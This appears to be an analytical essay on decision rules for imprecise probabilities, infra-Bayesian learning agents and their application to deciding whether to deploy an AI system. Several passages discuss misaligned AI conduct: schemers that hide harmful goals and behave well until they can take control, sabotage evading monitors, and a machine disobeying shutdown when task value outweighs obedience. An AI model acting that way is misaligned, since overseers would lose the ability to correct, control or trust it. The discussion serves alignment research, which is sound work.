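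Drawer A has an expected value of $3 in Box 1 and $5 in Box 2. If the player has no probability for which box it is, she should open drawer A under maxmin, because its lowest expected value is $3 and drawer B's is $2. She then has a 99% chance of losing $1,000. Soares concludes that maxmin is too cautious about uncertainty without probabilities and no more cautious than any other rule about the rest.

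Part of this criticism depends on treating dollars as utility. Someone who values every dollar equally and is certain of facing Box 1 should open drawer A too. But the example shows that maxmin makes the chooser act as if she were certain of Box 1. Someone with a precise credence would choose drawer A only if her credence in Box 1 were above 5/6.

Soares thinks caution belongs in the utilities. He would take $100 for certain over a gamble that pays $101 unless a thousand-sided die lands on 1, in which case he loses $898. The gamble pays slightly more on average, but the loss would hurt him more than the extra dollars would help. If the amounts were in units of utility instead of dollars, he would take the gamble, because they would already include how bad it feels to lose.

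This is a good argument about deployment. If the loss from unacceptable goals were more than 220 instead of 200, delaying would have a higher expected utility at every value of p from 0.29 to 0.75, and a developer following any of the five rules would delay. If the loss were less than about 13, a developer following any of them would deploy. The rules can disagree only when the loss is between about 13 and 220. When the possible harm is an irreversible catastrophe, a developer with any precise credence in the range may have enough reason to delay without a special rule for imprecise probabilities.

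In the preceding *Knightian uncertainty* post, Soares compares someone who follows maxmin to a Bayesian who is certain that, after she chooses, nature will choose the worst probabilities for her. Suppose one of two tennis players would beat the other 99 times in 100, but the maxmin follower has no idea which. A bookmaker offers her two-to-one odds on whichever player she picks. She refuses, because that player might be the weaker one.

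She can escape this result by tossing a fair coin to pick a player. Her chance of winning is then one half under every probability function in her set, so she accepts the bet. But once the coin has landed, she will want to withdraw, as with Raiffa's coin and Ellsberg's urn.

Soares also objects that someone who follows maxmin must play defensively forever, however favorable the world turns out to be. This is true only if belief inertia keeps evidence from changing the range of probabilities in her credal set. Suppose the developer sees the system pass up two independent chances to cheat, and each observation triples the odds that its goals are acceptable. The lowest value of p rises from 0.29 to about 0.79, and the lowest expected utility of deploying rises to about 36, so she should now deploy even under maxmin. This assumes that a system with unacceptable goals would cheat more often than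 one with acceptable goals, which may not be true of a schemer.

Soares is willing to assume the worst about anything an adversary controls. A schemer would be an adversary that controls its own behaviour but not the probability that training gave it harmful goals. A developer can allow for that behaviour without maxmin, by expecting a schemer to pass her tests. Soares accepts maxmin as a rule of thumb for people, because they tend to be overconfident and to value each extra dollar less than the last.

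The rule also doesn't always favour the option that looks more cautious. Suppose that during a delay a less careful competitor might release a harmful system, causing a loss of 200, and that the probability of this is anywhere from 0 to 0.7. The lowest expected utility of delaying is then −134, which is worse than the −113 for deploying, so maxmin recommends deployment. In the original example, the developer delayed because delaying had a known result.

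### Do permissive rules leave too much open?

E-admissibility and maximality don't settle whether the developer should deploy. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that such incomparability leads to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that credal sets are used partly to represent options a person can't compare, so incomparability is "not a bug, it's a feature". This is reasonable as a claim about her state of mind, but she still has to act, and remaining undecided leaves the system undeployed, just as choosing to delay would.

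One solution is to add a second rule. Levi allowed people to choose among the E-admissible options by comparing how badly each could turn out. In the coin example, someone who applies maxmin to only the E-admissible options chooses C. This settles the choice that E-admissibility leaves open, and it excludes D, which maxmin alone would select even though D isn't best at any probability. In the deployment example, the same procedure leads to delay.

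Other theories restrict a person's choices without always judging acts by the worst case. Sarah Moss suggests that a person identifies with one probability function in their set and acts on it through a series of choices. Under Susanna Rinard's theory, an act is definitely permissible only if it is permissible under every function in the set, so it is indeterminate whether the developer may deploy. Like Sud's rule, both theories forbid refusing both of Elga's bets.

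Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, shows that this success has a drawback. If someone faces the two choices from Ellsberg's urn one after the other, Moss's, Rinard's and Sud's theories can't justify the common preference for known chances in both. No single probability function in her set strictly favours the known chances in both choices. A function that gives black a probability of exactly 1/3 makes her indifferent, but then adding a tiny bonus to the bet on black should make her prefer that bet, and Bradley thinks someone who prefers known chances could reasonably turn it down.

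A defender of these theories could say that the common preferences are irrational. Bradley admits he has no decisive argument against this reply, but warns that the reasons for rejecting those preferences are often reasons for rejecting imprecise credences too. Maxmin handles both Ellsberg's and Elga's cases, provided the person looks ahead, though Bradley finds it unattractive for other reasons.

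### Where does the set end?

The choice can also depend on exactly where the credal set ends. The developer's range goes up to 0.75 because one of the three priors treats w² as uniform. If that prior treated w to the power of 1.9 as uniform instead, the range would end at about 0.732, just below the threshold for deploying. Deploying would no longer be E-admissible or maximal, although nothing about AI makes a power of 2 more reasonable than 1.9.

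In this example, the objection counts more against permissive rules than against maxmin. Under maxmin, the developer delays as long as the bottom of the range is below about 0.73, so widening the range to 0.07–0.999 would make no difference. But if the evidence had brought the bottom of the range close to 0.73, maxmin would have had the same problem.

Precise credences have the same problem. Someone whose only prior treats w² as uniform would also switch from deploying to delaying if she changed the power to 1.9. In either case, she can work out the threshold first and then ask whether her evidence rules out values of p on one side of it. This is usually easier than deciding exactly where a set should end, but it doesn't help if the threshold falls among values that some informed people would accept and others would exclude.

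### Cluelessness

So far the developer has been uncertain only about the system's goals. Her decision could also have effects that last for centuries. For example, a delay could give researchers time to make systems safer, or it could let a less careful company take the lead. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for cases where such effects are so hard to predict that one has no idea which option is better.

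Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness. In a simple case, helping an old lady across the road might start a chain of events that leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, but so might not helping her. Each such story has an equally plausible counterpart, so we should give the two equal credence, and their effects cancel out. James Lenman had presented such effects as a serious problem for judging acts by their consequences. Greaves replies that reasoning by indifference works well enough to solve the problem in simple cases.

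In complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to expect important effects in each direction but no clear way to weigh them. A charity that protects children from malaria, for instance, also affects future population size, and that effect might be good or bad. Bradley's distinction between strong and weak invariance helps explain how simple and complex cluelessness differ. In the simple case, every function in the credal set gives the two stories equal probability, so the effects cancel under each function. In the complex case, the long-term effects are good on balance under some functions and bad under others.

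The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2021) considers people who want to do as much good as possible. He concludes that if their credences about long-term effects are imprecise enough, they can't say that giving to a malaria charity is better than giving to a different charity that seems to do far less good.

This could happen in the deployment example. Suppose unacceptable goals would cause a loss of 300. Delaying is then better than deploying by between 20 and 204 for every p from 0.29 to 0.75. Now suppose delaying also has long-term effects whose expected value could be anywhere from −500 to 500. The total advantage of delaying then ranges from −480 to 704, so a permissive rule allows the developer to do either, even though delaying is clearly better on the short-term effects alone.

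One reply is to estimate the long-term effects as well as possible and choose the option with the highest expected value. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, notes that Greaves calls this the "sceptical response" and accepts that it may be right, while Mogensen calls it the "Naive Response". Mogensen doesn't think a precise value or a single probability distribution can reasonably summarise uncertainty this deep. Lewis treats complex cluelessness as having fragile credences, which a person would readily revise after more thought or evidence. On this view, the developer can act on her present estimate while recognising that it might soon change.

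A commenter on the forum post *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* argues that credences should be precise, and that an argument similar to the post's would leave people clueless about their own interests. This suggests that something is wrong with the argument for cluelessness if it depends only on ordinary unpredictability. But someone choosing a career can learn from other people's careers and may not care about effects centuries later. People making decisions about a new kind of AI system lack those advantages.

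In *Simplifying cluelessness*, Philip Trammell (2019) doubts that imprecise credences currently convey how serious cluelessness is, even if they turn out to be the correct explanation of it. He describes cluelessness as having no idea at all what to do, which is more serious than facing options with very uncertain values.

A person who accepts Mogensen's conclusion can still use other reasons to decide. For example, the developer might think she has a duty not to expose people to a serious risk without their consent. That would give her a reason to delay even if she couldn't say which option would have better consequences overall. But it wouldn't help someone who thinks only consequences matter.

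### Looking for plans that work under many assumptions

Robust decision making is a method of policy analysis that Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed for problems such as long-term water planning. Without first agreeing on probabilities, analysts run computer models of several proposed plans under thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions in which each plan fails to meet the decision-makers' goals. They then revise the plans, often by adding warning signs to watch for and actions to take if those signs appear. Finally, they ask how probable the remaining failure conditions would have to be to justify a different plan.

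A third option shows how this could help the developer. Suppose she can release the system to a small group, monitor it, and expand the release only if it behaves well. This yields 80 if the system's goals are acceptable and −20 if they aren't.

| Plan | Range of expected utilities | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | −113 to 25 | 133 |
| Delay | 20 | 35 |
| Limited release | 9 to 55 | 11 |

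The limited release is better than deploying now at every value of p in the range, so all five rules exclude immediate deployment. Maxmin still favours delay, because the minimum for delay is 20 and the minimum for the limited release is 9. But if the developer wants a plan whose regret never exceeds 15, only the limited release qualifies.

This result depends on the assumption that monitoring would reveal unacceptable goals while the developer could still withdraw the system. If a schemer behaved well until no one could stop it, the loss after a limited release could be 200 instead of 20. The expected utility of the plan would then be at most 10, so delaying would be better at every p in the range. The main purpose of robust decision making is to find assumptions like this, on which a whole plan depends. The developer can then investigate whether her monitoring would catch a system that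 was trying to hide its goals.

Analysts who use this method still have to judge which models and assumptions to include in the set and what counts as acceptable performance. They also can't test a plan against a possibility that no one has thought of. If no plan performs acceptably under every assumption they consider plausible, they have to decide which failures to risk, and probabilities become relevant again.

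Pilditch recommends drawing on research into decision-making under deep uncertainty, the field this method belongs to, when designing AI policy and AI tools for planners. One suggestion is to combine several interventions at points where a small change could have a large effect. The developer could, for example, pair a limited release with independent testing and a plan for withdrawal, so that her decision depends less on any one safeguard.

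## Can a learning agent be built on sets of priors?

A learning agent makes many more choices than a developer deciding whether to deploy a system, and it uses the results of each to improve the next. It therefore needs a way to update a set of probabilities as well as a rule for choosing. Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical framework for such an agent, and it starts from a weakness in the guarantees for Bayesian learners.

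### When the truth is not on the list

A learning problem is realizable if the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. Many guarantees for Bayesian learners depend on this condition. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a non-realizable environment as one that the agent does not or cannot consider possible when it starts learning.

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa argue that a highly capable AI is always in a non-realizable environment, because the world contains the AI itself and may contain even more complex agents. To predict another agent exactly, a learner would have to carry out that agent's computations as well as its own. Two equally powerful learners can't both do this, since each would have to simulate the other's simulation of itself. So even a learner that could conceive of every possibility would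 lack the computing power to use some hypotheses.

An example with invented numbers shows how a missing hypothesis can mislead a learner. Suppose a learner thinks that another system cooperates in each round with an independent probability of either 0.9 or 0.3, and considers the two equally likely. In fact, the system cooperates for 100 rounds and then never again. After those 100 rounds, the odds in favour of 0.9 are 3¹⁰⁰ to 1. Each refusal divides the odds by only 7, so after 56 refusals in a row the learner still thinks the system is more likely than not to cooperate in the next round.

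### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy originated most of the ideas in infra-Bayesianism. Her co-author, who posts as Diffractor (Alex Appel, according to Filan (2021)), wrote them up in 2020. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis doesn't have to describe the whole environment. For example, it might specify only that every second digit in a sequence is 0. The agent then treats the hypothesis as the set of all environments in which that is true, without giving those environments probabilities.

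The agent uses maxmin expected utility to choose a policy, which is a plan for what to do after every possible series of observations. Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever determines the worst case "Murphy". If no adversary exists, the agent will usually do better than the minimum it has planned for.

The agent can still use ordinary probabilities where it has them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of combining hypotheses, each of which is a set of environments. Suppose a policy guarantees 0.2 under one hypothesis and 0.8 under another. If the agent gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2, the policy is worth 0.5. If it has no probabilities for them, it pools the two sets, and the policy is worth 0.2. When every set contains a single environment and the agent has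 probabilities for all of them, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian.

### Why updating needs two more numbers

Applying Bayes' rule separately to each prior in a set can make an agent abandon a good plan. In an example adapted from Diffractor and Vanessa, an agent sees a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. It is in one of two environments and assigns no probabilities to them.

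In the Copy environment, the agent gets 1 for naming the side that shows and 0 otherwise. In the Reverse Heads environment, if the coin lands tails, the agent gets 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0.1 for saying "heads". The table gives the expected reward of each plan before the toss, excluding randomized plans.

| Plan | Copy | Reverse Heads | Lowest |
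|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that shows | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Name the opposite side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is always to say "tails". The coin then lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 1/2, so Bayes' rule doesn't rule out either. Saying "heads" now earns 1 in Copy and 0.1 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" earns 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse Heads. The lowest value is 0.1 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", so the agent says "heads" and abandons its plan, even though it had already allowed for the coin landing heads.

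Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by attaching two numbers to each member of the set. A member with probability function μ, scale λ and added constant b gives a plan with total reward f the value

λ E_μ[f] + b

λ starts at 1 and b at 0. After an observation, the agent multiplies λ by the probability that the member assigned to that observation. It also adds to b the reward it could have expected from the possibilities now ruled out, each weighted by its probability.

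In the example, λ becomes 1/2 in both environments. The agent would have said "tails" if the coin had landed tails, so b becomes 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 in Copy and 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads.

| Choice after heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.50 |

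These are the values the two plans had before the toss, so the agent keeps to its plan and says "tails". A final step rescales the whole set, without changing any ranking, so that a reward of 0 has a lowest value of 0 and a reward of 1 has a lowest value of 1.

The scale also lets evidence count against an environment. If a member gave the observation a probability of 0.01, and total reward lies between 0 and 1, the agent's present choice can change that member's value by at most 0.01. If the agent instead applied Bayes' rule to each member separately, it would scale that member's total probability back up to 1.

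The drawback is that the agent's choice after heads depends on what it would have earned after tails, even though tails can no longer happen. Elga's objection to letting past options affect a present choice therefore applies here too, but Diffractor and Vanessa require from the start that the agent keep to its original plan.

### Another agent with unknown goals

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that works around people. Fixed probabilities work fairly well for describing the robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but describing the people requires a set of probability distributions. The people may also react to how the robot treated them earlier.

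We can model an AI system with unknown goals in the same way. Suppose a learner can give it tasks. In this example, with invented figures, a completed task is worth 1, an uncompleted task is worth 0, and a successful act of sabotage is worth −10. Not using the system is also worth 0.

| What the learner knows | Lowest expected utility of using the system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −10 |
| A monitor stops at least 95% of sabotage attempts | −0.5 |
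| The same, and the system completes at least 80% of its tasks | 0.7 |

The learner uses the system only in the last case. The main gain from this approach is that the learner never needs a probability that the system has a harmful goal. However, the two constraints aren't equally secure. The first holds for any goal, provided that the monitor works against a system trying to defeat it. The second depends on the system's goal, because a schemer might complete 80 per cent of its tasks only until it had a chance to take control. Uncertainty about goals therefore remains, as uncertainty about which constraints will continue to hold.

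Another agent might also predict what the learner will do and act on the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that visibly contains a small prize. A predictor has put a large prize in the closed box only if it expected her to take that box alone. Ordinary environments respond only to an agent's actions, not to its policy, so Diffractor and Vanessa use the Nirvana trick to represent the predictor. They include an environment for each possible prediction, and give the agent an enormous reward if it ever acts contrary to the prediction. The agent plans for the worst case, which is then always an environment with a correct prediction, so it chooses as if its policy determined the prediction.

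Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian agent on this problem with prizes of 10 and 1. It took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below, which is the best policy. But they gave the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment tested how it chose, not whether it could learn that something was predicting it.

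### What caution costs

In another of their experiments, the agent chose between two options that each gave a reward with an unknown probability. It knew only that this probability was between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first option and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second, and that it could change every round. The agent always chose the second option, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4, and would have done so no matter how often the first option did better. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because an adversary could be making the first option look attractive. If there is no adversary, the agent is ignoring useful evidence. A Bayesian who gave equal weight to all the permitted probabilities would also start with the second option.

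A further experiment measured how much reward agents lose by being cautious. One option gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents did not know which was which. In risky worlds, the 0.7 option also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents had a prior of either 0.01 or 0.99. The table gives the median regret, which is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knew the true world.

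| Share of worlds that were risky | Infra-Bayesian | Bayesian with correct prior | Bayesian with wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | Not tested |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the large losses of a Bayesian with a very bad prior. But in mostly safe worlds it chose the worse option almost every time and lost about 100 times as much as a Bayesian with a good prior.

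The comparison leaves out more moderate priors. The results imply that an agent lost an average of 9.6 per round by choosing the trapped option in a risky world, and 0.4 per round by avoiding the better option in a safe one. A Bayesian who knew which option usually yielded more would therefore avoid it if she gave risky worlds a probability above 0.04. An agent could have gotten much of the protection in this experiment by giving risky worlds a small probability, which supports Soares's view that a large enough possible loss can justify caution without a special rule.

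### What has been proved about learning

To judge a learner that plans for the worst case, Kosoy and Appel compare it with an agent that already knows the true constraints. Let M be a hypothesis that gives each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and let V be the highest average reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew M. Then

regret after T rounds = T × V − expected total reward

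where the outcomes in each round are the worst that M allows. If regret grows in proportion to √T, the average loss per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so 100 times as many rounds cut it to a tenth.

Kosoy (2024) proved a bound of this kind, up to logarithmic factors, in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. In Kosoy's version, each option has a fixed but unknown set of distributions, and an adversary may pick a different distribution from that set each round. In an example about traffic lights, the average number of trips out of a neighbourhood is an unknown constant, but people may divide their trips between the beach and the cinema in any way, even in response to the lights.

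The proof needs four assumptions:

- Each set constrains only the average outcome of an option.
- The constraints are equations, such as "the two kinds of trip add up to this number", and not inequalities.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too steeply.
- A limited number of unknown quantities determine the sets, and they enter the equations linearly.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a list of hypotheses that fit the results so far and acts on the one with the highest guaranteed reward. The agent is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about everything that hypothesis leaves open. It repeats the best option under the chosen hypothesis until the results can rule out a substantial part of the list. The agent does well if the hypothesis is right and soon finds out if it is wrong. When hypotheses that would lead to bad choices also predict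 clearly different outcomes, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The second assumption matters for AI because facts about safety are often inequalities, such as an upper limit on how often sabotage succeeds. Kosoy describes a family of inequality constraints in D dimensions for which regret over T rounds grows at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)). With 21 dimensions this is T^0.9, so a thousand times as many rounds would at best halve the average regret per round. This makes it hard for an agent to learn an unknown limit, but doesn't prevent it from using a limit it already knows.

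Appel and Kosoy allow a hypothesis to assign any closed convex set to each action. Their learner uses a forecasting method modelled on a prediction market, in which each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against any forecast outside that hypothesis's set. The algorithm chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant whatever happens. If the forecasts kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, its bettor's wealth would eventually exceed that total, which is impossible, so the total error is limited. Another bettor profits when the forecasts are too optimistic about rewards.

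With this method, Appel and Kosoy improved Kosoy's bound for linear bandits. They also proved a √T bound for problems with several steps per episode, finitely many states and actions, and a return to the starting state after each episode. The best earlier bound for these problems grew as T^(2/3). Appel and Kosoy's general upper and lower bounds don't match exactly, but together they show which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn at this kind of rate.

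Their guarantee partly answers the objection that such a learner is too cautious. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the learner's average reward approaches what it could guarantee under the most favourable true one. In the example of the monitored system, a learner that considered all three rows would eventually do about as well as the third row allows, if that row was true. But the guarantee still requires at least one of the learner's hypotheses to be true, which is a weaker form of the old assumption.

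The guarantee is also a poor fit for irreversible harm. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a catastrophe can lose the agent at most one round's reward. Regret of √T over T = 1,000,000 rounds would allow a total loss of 1,000, which is equivalent to a thousand rounds with the worst possible result. If the world resets after each episode, no disaster in it is permanent.

Statisticians have a parallel theory for learning from data without choosing actions. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024), by Caprio and colleagues, uses credal sets to represent how the source of the data may vary. Suppose a model makes errors in 1 per cent of ordinary cases and 20 per cent of unusual ones. If unusual cases could make up 10 to 50 per cent of the cases it will handle, its expected error rate is between 2.9 and 10.5 per cent. A developer could use such a range for a system meant for unfamiliar conditions, but someone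 still has to justify the limits of 10 and 50 per cent.

### What is still missing

Aryal and colleagues describe their program as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes, few hypotheses and no lasting state, so the agent's actions don't change the situation it faces next. They had not yet extended it to decisions with several steps, continuous states or the neural networks that large AI systems use. Its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

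The theory has a similar gap. It began with the observation that learners have limited computing power, but Kosoy left computing time out of the analysis, and Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm is not efficient. They leave open whether any algorithm can achieve √T regret on their multi-step problems in a reasonable time.

### A machine's uncertainty about people

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider the reverse case, in which a machine is unsure what a person wants. They start from the assistance game, where the machine's only objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The machine can act, do nothing or defer to the person, who can then approve the action or switch the machine off.

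In their version, the machine learns the person's utility function from information she sends it about her preferences. They prove that if she is fully rational, the machine will always remain under her supervision. If she sometimes makes mistakes, it will always remain under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. A machine that makes a single best guess about her utility function may treat its own judgment as better than hers.

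The second result concerns incomplete preferences, where a person can't compare some options. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better. Someone forced to choose between answers she can't compare may choose differently on another day, as in Mahtani's example of unstable betting. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look irrational to a machine that learns from her choices. They conclude that the machine should allow for incomplete preferences instead of treating such reversals as mistakes.

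The third result is about shutdown. Suppose a machine adds the value of obeying a shutdown instruction to the value of its task. If obeying is worth 100, the machine will disobey whenever it can gain more than 100 by finishing the task. Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking actions first by whether they respect the instruction, and comparing their other benefits only to break ties. No amount of task value can then justify disobedience. They call such preferences non-Archimedean, because one consideration counts infinitely more than another. The value of shutting down must also depend on the person's instruction, or the machine would have a reason to cause or prevent the instruction.

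An absolute priority has a drawback when outcomes are uncertain. If the machine ranks actions first by their probability of respecting the instruction, it will give up any amount of useful work to raise that probability by even one in a billion. Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge that a preference that depends on the instruction is hard to learn from data about people's choices.

Their results describe what a machine needs if it already aims to satisfy human preferences, but not how likely training is to produce a machine with that aim.
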